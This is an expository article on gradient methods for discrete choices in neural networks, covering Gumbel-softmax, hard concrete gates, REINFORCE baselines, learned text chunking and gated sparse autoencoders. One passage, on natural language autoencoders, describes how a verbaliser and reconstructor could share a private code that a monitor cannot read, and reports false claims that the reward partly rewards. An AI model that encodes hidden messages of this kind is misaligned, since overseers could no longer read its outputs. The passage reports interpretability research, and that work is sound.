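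The trick works because $-\log u_i$ behaves like the waiting time for a random alarm. Dividing it by $\pi_i$ gives an alarm that rings at rate $\pi_i$. Since

$$\log \pi_i + g_i = -\log\!\left(\frac{-\log u_i}{\pi_i}\right),$$

the largest sum belongs to the earliest alarm, and alarm $i$ rings first with probability $\pi_i$.

The noise doesn't depend on the model's weights, so only the argmax still blocks the gradient. The relaxation replaces it with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

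$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Two groups published this formula independently. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) named it Gumbel-softmax in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) named it Concrete in *The Concrete Distribution*. $y$ approaches the hard choice as $\tau$ falls towards zero and an even blend as $\tau$ rises. At any temperature, rounding $y$ to its largest entry gives option $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$.

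The table follows one draw among three options.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Log probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Random number $u$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gumbel noise | −0.19 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| Sum | −0.88 | −0.17 | −1.24 |
| Hard choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft choice, τ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Soft choice, τ = 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.9991 | 0.00002 |

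The noise makes B win this draw, although A is more likely overall. At a temperature of 1, the later layers receive a blend that is only 54% B. At 0.1 they receive almost pure B, but the gradient nearly vanishes. The slope of B's entry with respect to its own score is $y_B(1-y_B)/\tau$, which is 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 0.009 at 0.1. If the top two sums had tied, the slope would have been about 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 2.5 at 0.1. The gradient is therefore noisy at low temperatures, because most draws give almost no gradient and a few near-ties give a very large one. For this reason, Jang and colleagues usually start at a high temperature and gradually lower it, which is called annealing.

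They also proposed straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which uses the hard choice in the forward pass and the slope of $y$ in the backward pass. Shah and colleagues point out that the method's temperature affects only the backward pass. The forward pass always draws from the full probabilities, so designers can't reduce its randomness.

### Information that rounding throws away

A soft choice can carry more information than a hard one. Suppose an encoder receives a number $x$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and must pass it to a decoder by choosing between two codes. The decoder assigns each code a value and outputs the weighted average of the two values. With a soft choice and no noise, the encoder can put weight $x$ on a code with value 1 and weight $1-x$ on a code with value 0. The output is then exactly $x$, and the training loss is zero.

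If the designers round the choice, the output becomes 0 or 1 and the mean squared error rises to 1/12, or about 0.083. Codes worth 0.25 and 0.75 would have given an error of 1/48, or about 0.021. Soft training reached a perfect score, but the resulting hard system has four times the error of the best one available. Soft training unintentionally rewards sending information through the blending weights, and rounding discards that information. Shah and colleagues describe this as "cheating by encoding information in floating-point operations".

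Gumbel noise randomly changes the weights on every draw, which makes such cheating harder but not impossible. A hard choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, but Maddison and colleagues warn that a relaxed one can carry more if its values cluster around an intermediate blend. They proved that no such cluster can form when the temperature is at most $1/(n-1)$. This limit turned out to be stricter than necessary. With eight options it is 1/7, while the best temperature in their experiments was 2/3.

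In one experiment, networks were trained at a range of temperatures to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. Each network's loss was then measured with soft and with hard choices. At high temperatures, the units settled on intermediate values, and the networks performed worse with hard choices than with soft ones.

With a suitable temperature, soft training can still produce a good hard model. Jang and colleagues compared methods on the same digit-completion task and on a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate images. Each hidden layer consisted of 20 choices, each with ten options. All the losses below come from test images with hard choices, so they include any increase caused by rounding.

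| Training method | Digit completion | Image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function estimator | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| Straight-through estimator | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 59.7 | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |

The fully soft method did best, even though it was the only one of the four whose forward pass differed from the deployed model's. In this case, having a better gradient helped more than having a matching forward pass.

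The gap between training and inference is more troublesome in networks of logic gates. During training, each position holds a weighted blend of possible gates, but designers then keep only the most probable one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy to training with these blends. It instead uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax, so that every forward pass during training uses one gate per position.

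Closing this gap does not guarantee a good hard network. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) shows that even when a relaxed network is optimal and puts nearly all its weight on one gate at each position, keeping the most probable gates can give a network much worse than the best hard one. Measuring how much rounding raises the error also doesn't show how far the result is from the best hard system. In the two-code example, rounding raised the error by 0.083, but the result was only 0.0625 worse than the best hard system.

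### Noise and falling temperatures

Gumbel noise creates an unintended incentive to widen the gaps between scores. The spread of the noise is fixed, but the scores can grow without limit during training. In a two-way choice where one option leads by $l$, the noise reverses the decision with probability $1/(1+e^l)$. That is 12% for a lead of 2, 0.7% for a lead of 5 and 0.005% for a lead of 10. If reversing the decision raises the loss, training can lower the loss by widening the existing lead.

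Once the noise is gone, only the sign of the lead matters, so a larger lead brings no benefit. During training, a gate with a very large lead almost never selects the other option and receives almost no gradient. But a larger lead also moves the gate away from intermediate values, which makes rounding safer.

With annealing, whichever option leads when the temperature drops will probably stay ahead, even if the other would have turned out better after more training. This happens because the slope for the trailing option shrinks. For two options whose scores differ by 1, without noise, that slope is 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0005 at a temperature of 0.1. Noise weakens the leader's advantage by reversing a lead of 1 in 27% of draws, but it stops helping once the scores have grown.

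The published experiments don't show much harm from annealing. Jang and colleagues found that various schedules worked well, and a fixed temperature of 1 was enough for digit completion. Maddison and colleagues kept all their temperatures fixed and didn't find annealing to be important. But both groups worked with small image models.

### Gates that can reach exactly zero

A Concrete gate comes close to zero but never reaches it, so it cannot remove part of a network during training. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this by stretching the gate's range and clipping it. They multiply each weight, or each group of weights, by a random gate $z$:

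$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

The first formula is the two-option version of the Concrete distribution, with temperature $\beta$. The second stretches the result from the range 0 to 1 to the range $\gamma$ to $\zeta$, which is $-0.1$ to $1.1$ with the published settings. It then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1, giving the hard concrete distribution. Training adjusts $\alpha$ and keeps the other settings fixed.

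The gate makes an L0 penalty trainable because the probability that it is open has a simple formula:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of active weights, which changes smoothly with $\alpha$. With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\log\alpha = 0$, the gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest, so it adds 0.83 to the expected number. Unlike an L1 penalty, a penalty on this number does not push the surviving weights toward zero.

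The finished network runs without noise, so it again differs from the one that was trained. Its gate value is $1.2\,\text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha) - 0.1$, clipped to the same range, which is zero when $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.4. A gate at that boundary was still open in 31% of training draws, so the finished network drops some parts that the rest of the network could sometimes use during training. A gate with $\log\alpha = 0$ ends up at 0.5, or half open.

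Clipping also blocks the main loss's gradient whenever it sets the sampled gate to exactly 0 or 1. At $\log\alpha = -6$, the gate opens in only about 1% of draws, so the main loss rarely provides a gradient that could reopen it.

Louizos and colleagues used the trained gates to prune a digit classifier from 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons to 219 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 100. The pruned network had a test error of 1.4%. The three earlier methods they compared it with had errors of 1.8%, but removed more of the hidden neurons.

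The experiments also showed that removing weights does not reduce computation proportionally. In LeNet-5, the first two layers scan filters across the image and do most of the computation, but they contain few of the weights. A uniform penalty kept all 20 filters in the first layer and 25 of 50 in the second, while cutting a later layer from 800 units to 45. Penalising the filters more heavily to speed up the network left 9 and 18 filters in the first two layers and raised the error from 0.9% to 1.0%.

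### Scoring sampled choices

Sampling avoids the softened model altogether. With $f_i$ as the loss after choosing option $i$, the identity $\nabla\pi_i = \pi_i\nabla\log\pi_i$ turns the exact gradient of the expected loss into an average over random draws, so training no longer has to run the network for every option:

$$\nabla \sum_i \pi_i f_i = \sum_i \pi_i\, f_i \nabla\log\pi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z)\big].$$

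The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, draws one option $z$, measures the loss, and multiplies it by the gradient of that option's log probability. It never differentiates the loss with respect to the choice, so the rest of the system can contain any number of non-differentiable steps.

The drawback of this estimator is its high variance. Suppose a gate opens with probability 0.5, and the loss is 10.0 when it is open and 10.2 when it is shut. The gradient of the log probability with respect to the gate's score is +0.5 for an open gate and −0.5 for a shut one, so a single draw gives an estimate of either +5.0 or −5.1. The average is −0.05, which is correct, but each estimate is about 100 times larger in magnitude. Averaging roughly 10,000 draws would bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient itself.

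Almost all of this noise comes from the part of the loss that the gate doesn't affect. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the loss removes it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - b)\,\nabla\log\pi(z)\big].$$

With a baseline of 10.1, both draws in the example give exactly −0.05. The average stays correct for any baseline that doesn't depend on the draw, because $\nabla\log\pi(z)$ averages to zero. In a network with many random choices, a single baseline can't remove all the variance, since each choice's estimate is also affected by all the other choices. Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions. They describe several better baselines, including a moving average of past losses, a small network that predicts the loss from the input, and the average loss of other samples for the same input.

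*REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) uses the relaxation as a baseline, because a soft choice made with the same noise as the hard choice usually gives a similar loss. Subtracting the soft loss would normally bias the gradient, because the soft loss depends on the draw, so REBAR adds back the average of what it subtracted. It computes part of this correction by backpropagating through the soft choice. The correction cancels the relaxation's bias and keeps the noise reduction. REBAR can also adjust the temperature during training.

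RELAX, the method in *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017), learns its baseline function. On variational autoencoders, it trained better than REBAR in every experiment, mainly because it converged faster. But for the nonlinear models, validation performance got worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

Score-function estimators and relaxations each do better on some models. Maddison and colleagues compared the two on models of handwritten digits, using one sample per image. With two linear layers of hidden choices, a score-function method with learned baselines had a test loss of 92.9, compared with 102.1 for the relaxation. With one nonlinear layer, the relaxation did slightly better, with a loss of 92.1 compared with 93.8.

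The score-function estimator has the mildest unintended objective of these methods. For a single unrestricted choice, the expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the best option, which is what the designers want. But the rest of the network trains on randomly sampled choices, so it must learn to handle bad draws that never occur if the deployed model always takes the top option. Some ways of reducing the estimator's variance also reintroduce bias.

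### H-Net's learned text boundaries

Language models usually read tokens that a fixed program, the tokeniser, has cut from the text. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces H-Net, a model that reads raw bytes and learns where to place the boundaries between chunks. (A letter of English takes one byte.) A small encoder processes every byte, a large main network processes one vector per chunk, and a small decoder predicts the next byte. Whether to place a boundary is a yes-or-no decision, and H-Net combines several methods to get a gradient through it.

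1. **Routing.** The router compares each byte's vector with the previous one. The boundary probability is $p_t = \tfrac12(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1}))$, where $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned projections of the two vectors. H-Net places a boundary wherever $p_t \ge 0.5$.
2. **Selection.** Only the vectors at boundaries enter the main network.
3. **Smoothing.** H-Net keeps a running blend of the earlier chunks, $\bar z_{t-1}$, and moves it towards each new output $\hat z_t$ of the main network by a fraction equal to that chunk's boundary probability $P_t$: $\bar z_t = \bar z_{t-1} + P_t(\hat z_t - \bar z_{t-1})$.
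4. **Expansion.** H-Net repeats each smoothed vector until the next boundary and multiplies it by a confidence factor. The confidence is $p_t$ at a boundary and $1-p_t$ elsewhere. A straight-through step sets the factor to 1 in the forward pass but keeps its gradient.

The two routes for the gradient measure different things. In the smoothing step, the derivative with respect to $P_t$ is $\hat z_t - \bar z_{t-1}$, the difference between using the new chunk and keeping the old ones. This resembles the difference between branches, which is not available from a plain hard decision. The confidence factor only measures whether a larger copy of the current vector would help, not whether the boundary belongs elsewhere.

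H-Net uses hard boundaries in both training and deployment. It also keeps its smoothing in the deployed model, which avoids the usual gap between training and deployment.

The main loss doesn't measure computing cost, so H-Net needs an auxiliary loss to control the number of chunks. If $F$ is the fraction of bytes with a boundary, $G$ the average boundary probability and $N$ the target number of bytes per chunk, the ratio loss is

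$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\big).$$

$F$ is a count and has no usable gradient, so the loss gradient flows only through $G$. The slope with respect to $G$ is $\frac{N}{N-1}(NF-1)$, so training lowers the probabilities when there are too many boundaries and raises them when there are too few.

The loss pushes the model towards the target, but its value is a poor measure of how close the model is. For $N = 6$, the value is 1 when $F$ and $G$ both equal 1/6, but it drops to 0.6 if every probability is just below 0.5 and there are no boundaries. Training doesn't stay there, because the slope of the loss pushes the probabilities up across the threshold. Hwang and colleagues saw the loss fall below 1 during training, but found that it still guided the compression well, since the probabilities moved towards 0 and 1, which brought $F$ and $G$ together.

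The balance between the losses also affects the chunk size. The model that Hwang and colleagues trained at the smaller budget had a target of six bytes per chunk and a weight of 0.03 on the ratio loss, and it ended up with 4.8 bytes per chunk. A version with two nested levels of chunks had a target of nine bytes and reached 7.0.

They tested three parts of the mechanism by removing or replacing each in turn in a two-level model, leaving the ratio loss in place.

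- **No smoothing:** the compression ratio swung widely throughout training, and predictions became much worse.
- **No comparison of neighbours:** a router that predicted each boundary from a single vector gave less steady compression and somewhat worse predictions.
- **No straight-through step:** the model multiplied each vector by the confidence itself, so the gradient still flowed but uncertain vectors shrank. This also did moderate harm.

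Smoothing may have a large effect because it is the route that compares two alternatives, or because its blending softens the effect of a poor boundary. Removing smoothing removes both, so the ablation doesn't separate the two explanations.

The next table compares H-Net with other ways of placing boundaries, given the same amount of compute. It shows prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better.

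| Boundaries | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tokeniser | 0.756 | 0.730 |
| Every six bytes | 0.780 | not tested |
| At spaces and similar characters | 0.755 | 0.726 |
| Learned, one level | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| Learned, two levels | 0.743 | 0.715 |

With one level, most learned boundaries fell at spaces, and they did no better on English than a simple rule that cuts at spaces. The gain came from adding a second level, for which no such simple rule exists. On Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the two-level model reached 0.703, compared with 0.748 for the rule and 0.740 for a tokeniser.

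### The same boundaries by sampling

Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, learned text boundaries with a score-function estimator instead. Their model samples each boundary and uses how well it predicts the following bytes as the reward. Plain REINFORCE was too noisy to learn efficiently from one sample per text, so they reduced the variance in three ways.

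First, the method subtracts from the reward a baseline that the model predicts from its early byte-level vectors, before the boundaries have any effect. This removes the part of the reward that depends only on how hard the next byte is to guess. The method also discounts later rewards by 1% per byte, so that the estimate for each boundary depends mostly on nearby text. Finally, it subtracts the average over the batch at each position.

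Only the discount adds bias. A benefit 100 bytes after a boundary counts for about 37% of its full value, so training favours boundaries whose benefits come soon after them.

Like H-Net, this method needs an auxiliary loss to limit the number of boundaries, since the main loss alone would lead to a boundary after every byte. This auxiliary loss is $\bar l \cdot \text{stop\_gradient}(\bar p - \text{target})$, where $\bar l$ is the average boundary score and $\bar p$ is the average probability. It pushes all scores down equally when $\bar p$ is above the target and up equally when $\bar p$ is below it.

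With 147-million-parameter models and a target of one boundary per five bytes, the results on unseen web text were as follows.

| Boundary method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.376 |
| Straight-through with Gumbel noise | 1.372 |
| H-Net's method | 1.386 |
| Standard tokeniser | 1.299 |
| Score-function estimator | 1.297 |

The sampled boundaries matched those of a tokeniser, and a simpler version of the same method reached 1.280. On Python code, 90-million-parameter models scored 0.568 with sampled boundaries and 0.769 with H-Net's method.

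The comparison with H-Net is less conclusive. In Dauncey and Wattenhofer's experiments, H-Net's boundaries did worse than evenly spaced ones, whereas Hwang and colleagues found that they did clearly better in much larger models. The architecture may explain part of the difference. Dauncey and Wattenhofer used a plain transformer throughout, and in the original H-Net experiments, transformer layers in the encoder and decoder gave by far the worst results of the layer types tested.

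### Bottlenecks made of text

The score-function approach can also train a system that passes information through sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe a language model's activations in English. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a short text. A second model, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from the text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study.

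The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because its output is a smooth function of its weights. The verbaliser affects the loss only through the words it samples, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, with the negative squared reconstruction error as its reward. For the openly released versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several texts for each activation and scores each one against the group average as a baseline. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which trained a version for the open model Qwen3-8B, sampled eight texts per activation.

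The reconstruction error does not depend on whether the text is readable or true. If the verbaliser wrote "cat" wherever it now writes "France", and the reconstructor learned the same substitution, the error would not change. Any private code that both models share works as well as English. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore studies the pair as emergent communication, in which a writer and a reader develop a language by training together.

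Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Without this warm start, training was unstable and the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They also added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It increases as the verbaliser's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The penalty discourages a private code, but it favours text close to the original writing style and does not check whether a statement is true.

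The warm start alone explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing the texts or removing contradictions hurt reconstruction more, and this effect may have grown late in training, but those changes also remove information.

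The texts became more informative about known facts, such as a user's occupation, even though this wasn't part of the reward. But writing quality declined steadily, and the verbaliser kept making false claims about the source text at a substantial, roughly constant rate. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, so the reward favours accuracy to some extent. False claims related to the topic also helped the reconstructor, so the reward also encourages the verbaliser to keep inventing plausible details.

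## Training a gate with an auxiliary reconstruction task

An auxiliary loss can train a hard decision without a surrogate derivative, a continuous relaxation or random sampling. Its gradient is exact, but for a different task. In the gated sparse autoencoder, a hard gate learns from an auxiliary reconstruction task, and the trained autoencoder doesn't use that task's output.

### Sparse autoencoders and shrinkage

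A language model represents each token with vectors of activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. This works when only a few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i$, most of them zero and none negative. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as

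$$\hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1. The standard loss adds an L1 penalty, with weight $\lambda$, to the squared reconstruction error:

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

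The L1 penalty makes the active features too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an input contains a single feature of size 1, and the autoencoder estimates its size as $f$. The loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is half the true size. This makes the reconstruction less accurate without making it sparser, because one feature is active whether $f$ is 0.5 or 1.

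The plain L1 method is still used. *EXPOSE* (2026) applies it to a model of pathology images, expanding each vector of 768 numbers into 3,840 features. Its later analysis uses the averaged feature activations.

### A gate path and a magnitude path

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that the encoder has two jobs. It detects which features are present, and it estimates how large they are. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty, so they gave each job its own path:

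$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad m = W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}.$$

Feature $i$ is active when its gate score $\pi_i$ is positive. Its activation is then $\max(m_i, 0)$, and otherwise it is zero.

The gated autoencoder ties the weights of its two encoders, because separate encoders would raise the total number of weights by half. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned positive factor, $\exp(r_i)$. Both paths therefore use the same direction for each feature, but they can scale and shift the result differently. With tied weights, the two paths are equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU activation function, whose output jumps from zero once its input passes a threshold. The next section describes how to train this threshold directly.

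### Why the obvious loss fails

The natural loss, which adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the sum of the gate's outputs, gives no gradient for learning when the gate should open. Each output is 0 or 1, so the sum is the number of active features, but both terms of the loss depend on the gate through a step function, whose slope is zero.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues repaired the penalty by applying it to the positive part of the gate scores, before the step. This gives the gate a gradient, but only towards closing. They therefore added an auxiliary task in which the same positive gate scores have to reconstruct the input. The full loss is

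$$\underbrace{\lVert x - \hat x(\tilde f) \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_i \max(\pi_i, 0)}_{\text{sparsity}} + \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat x_{\text{frozen}}(\max(\pi, 0)) \rVert^2}_{\text{auxiliary}},$$

where $\tilde f$ is the gated autoencoder's actual output and $\hat x_{\text{frozen}}$ is a frozen copy of the decoder. The terms change different weights.

| Term | Encoder directions | Gate bias | Magnitude scale and shift | Decoder directions |
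|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Yes, through the magnitude path | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparsity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Auxiliary | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The decoder's bias is a special case because the sparsity and auxiliary terms can still change it. The auxiliary term decodes with a frozen copy of the bias, but in the published pseudo-code the encoder also subtracts the bias from the input, with no stop-gradient there.

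The gate bias sets how strong the evidence for a feature must be before its gate opens, and it receives no gradient from the reconstruction term. That term does change the encoder directions, because the two paths share them, but its gradient reflects only their effect on the magnitudes, not on which gates open.

With one feature, the scheme works as intended. Suppose the feature has size $a$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. For a positive gate score $\pi$, the sparsity and auxiliary terms add up to $(a - \pi)^2 + 0.4\pi$, so the best score is $a - 0.2$. A feature of size 1 gets a gate score of 0.8. The step function's output depends only on whether the score is positive, so the magnitude path can supply the correct value of 1. A feature of size 0.15 stays off because $a - 0.2$ is negative.

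A gate that is closed on an input gets no gradient from any of the three terms, except through the weights it shares with other features. The rectifier blocks the gradient from the sparsity and auxiliary terms, and the closed gate blocks the gradient from the reconstruction term by multiplying the magnitude by zero. Features can therefore die, meaning they no longer activate on any input. To address this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues periodically reinitialised features that almost never activated.

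The auxiliary task runs the decoder a second time, which adds 50% to the compute of each training step. Total training time usually increases by much less, because much of it is spent generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk. With tied weights, the finished autoencoder takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary one.

### The objection to the auxiliary task

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks questioned the auxiliary term. The gate only determines which features should be active, so Marks saw no reason to train it to produce good coefficients. The intuitive loss would keep the reconstruction and sparsity terms and drop the auxiliary one. Marks guessed that this might fail because the gate scores would become tiny but stay positive, making the sparsity penalty negligible.

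Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the failure would be more complete. Without the auxiliary term, only the sparsity penalty would train the gate, and that penalty is lowest when every gate is closed. A smooth gate, such as a sigmoid, would make the auxiliary term unnecessary because the main reconstruction loss could train the gate. But a smooth gate would be a relaxation, and relaxations bring a mismatch between training and deployment.

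Marks agreed that some reconstruction signal was needed but was "a little bit dissatisfied" because the auxiliary term optimises something "that we don't especially want". The finished autoencoder never uses the reconstruction made from gate scores.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, the lead author, agreed with this description and defended the choice on practical grounds. Ordinary sparse autoencoders already learn from L1-penalised reconstruction, which seems to train their encoders to detect features reasonably well even though it shrinks the feature activations. The auxiliary and sparsity terms train the gate in the same way. Rajamanoharan added that better auxiliary tasks, or entirely different losses, might well exist.

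Another commenter, jacob_drori, asked why the step function was needed, since a learned rescaling of each feature could undo the shrinkage. Shah answered that shrinkage is only one of the biases that L1 introduces. The gate scores are "tainted" by the penalty, so the design should use as little information from them as possible. The step function keeps only whether each feature is on or off, and the magnitude path determines everything else.

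This defence assumes that the one bit is correct. That holds for a single feature, because we can reach any threshold by choosing $\lambda$, but the bit can be wrong when features overlap.

### Two overlapping features

Suppose an input contains two features with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, both of length 1. Their overlap is the cosine $c$ of the angle between them, and their sizes are $a_1 \ge a_2 > 0$:

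$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2.$$

Assume that the decoder already has the correct directions and that the gate can find the best scores for this input. Let $e_i = a_i - \pi_i$ be the amount by which each score falls short. While both scores are positive, the sparsity and auxiliary terms add up to

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2c\,e_1 e_2 + \lambda(\pi_1 + \pi_2).$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to both scores to zero gives

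$$2(e_1 + c\,e_2) = \lambda, \qquad 2(e_2 + c\,e_1) = \lambda,$$

so both features shrink by the same amount, $\lambda/(2(1+c))$. The weaker feature stays on only if it is larger than that:

$$a_2 > \frac{\lambda}{2(1+c)}.$$

The designers' actual goal is a good reconstruction from few features. A direct L0 penalty expresses this by charging a fixed cost $\lambda_0$ for each active feature, whatever its size. Keeping both features gives a perfect reconstruction at a cost of $2\lambda_0$. If the weaker one is dropped, the stronger one can grow to cover the part of $a_2 d_2$ that lies along $d_1$. The remaining squared error is $a_2^2(1-c^2)$, and the cost falls to $\lambda_0$. Keeping the weaker feature is therefore worthwhile only if

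$$a_2 > \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_0}{1-c^2}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.04$, the two rules agree when the features don't overlap.

| Overlap $c$ | Smallest weaker feature kept by the L1 task | Smallest weaker feature worth keeping under L0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.210 |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.459 |

As positive overlap grows, the weaker feature adds less that the stronger one couldn't cover, so the L0 threshold rises. The L1 threshold falls instead, because the L1 penalty shrinks the stronger feature and leaves an error that points partly along the weaker one. Opening the weaker gate reduces this error, so the auxiliary task encourages it to open. The finished autoencoder doesn't have this error, because the magnitude path isn't penalised.

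When two features have sizes of 1 and 0.2 and an overlap of 0.6, the L1 task opens the gate for the weaker feature, which the designers would rather leave out. The L1 loss is lowest, at 0.430, when both gates are open, with scores of 0.875 and 0.075. It is 0.434 when only the stronger feature's gate is open. The L0 loss is 0.080 when both features are kept and 0.066 when only the stronger one is kept, at size 1.12.

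For features that point in partly opposite directions, the L1 task makes the opposite error and drops features worth keeping. Changing $\lambda$ can't fix both cases. Raising it to 0.8 would give the right threshold of 0.25 at an overlap of 0.6, but it would double the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 for features that don't overlap.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. If each pair of $n$ features overlaps by $c$, the L1 threshold becomes $\lambda/(2(1+(n-1)c))$. For eight features with overlaps of 0.08, the L1 threshold is 0.128, about as low as for two features with an overlap of 0.6, while the L0 threshold is almost unchanged at 0.203.

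The example idealises the gated autoencoder in several ways. A real gate applies one fixed direction and bias to every input, so it learns a compromise across inputs rather than the best solution for each. The magnitude path has the same limitation, so it can't enlarge the stronger feature exactly when the weaker one is dropped. The decoder directions are also learned and may end up overlapping less than in the example. The calculation therefore shows that the auxiliary task and the designers' goal have different optima, but not how much this difference reduces accuracy in practice.

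### Results on language models

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ordinary autoencoders on a one-layer language model called GELU-1L, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B. They gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more features to compensate for the extra compute that gated autoencoders use per training step.

They measured shrinkage with a number $\gamma$, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ minimizes the squared error. A value of 1 means no systematic bias, and a value below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. Marks found an error in the first version's formula for $\gamma$, but correcting it barely changed the results because the error vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

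The paper measures fidelity by how much the language model's prediction loss rises when its activations are replaced with the reconstructions. The table shows results from layer 20 of Gemma-7B for pairs of autoencoders with similar numbers of active features.

| Activations | Autoencoder | Average active features | $\gamma$ | Rise in language-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Ordinary | 27.8 | 0.879 | 0.486 |
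| | Gated | 28.0 | 0.997 | 0.251 |
| MLP output | Ordinary | 24.5 | 0.869 | 0.025 |
| | Gated | 24.4 | 1.004 | 0.018 |
| Attention output | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0.759 | 0.007 |
| | Gated | 18.7 | 1.016 | 0.004 |

The residual stream is the running vector to which each attention and MLP layer adds its output. Shrinkage almost disappeared in the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. On the residual stream, a gated autoencoder with 12.3 active features did as well as an ordinary one with 27.8.

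The pattern is less consistent in layer 6 of Gemma-7B, where many of the ordinary autoencoders had a $\gamma$ above 1, and one reached 1.606. Only 5% of that autoencoder's features were still alive, so problems other than shrinkage were affecting its reconstructions.

The conference version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that ordinary autoencoders tend to have many features with very small activations. These features count as active but contribute little, and removing them after training might also provide some of the gated version's advantage with less effort.

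The features were about as interpretable as before. Raters, all authors or colleagues, judged 342 features without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from. They scored each feature as uninterpretable (0), maybe interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

### What the ablations isolate

The gated autoencoder differs from the ordinary one in several ways, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues varied these differences one at a time. They ran these ablations only on GELU-1L and compared whole curves of fidelity against the number of active features.

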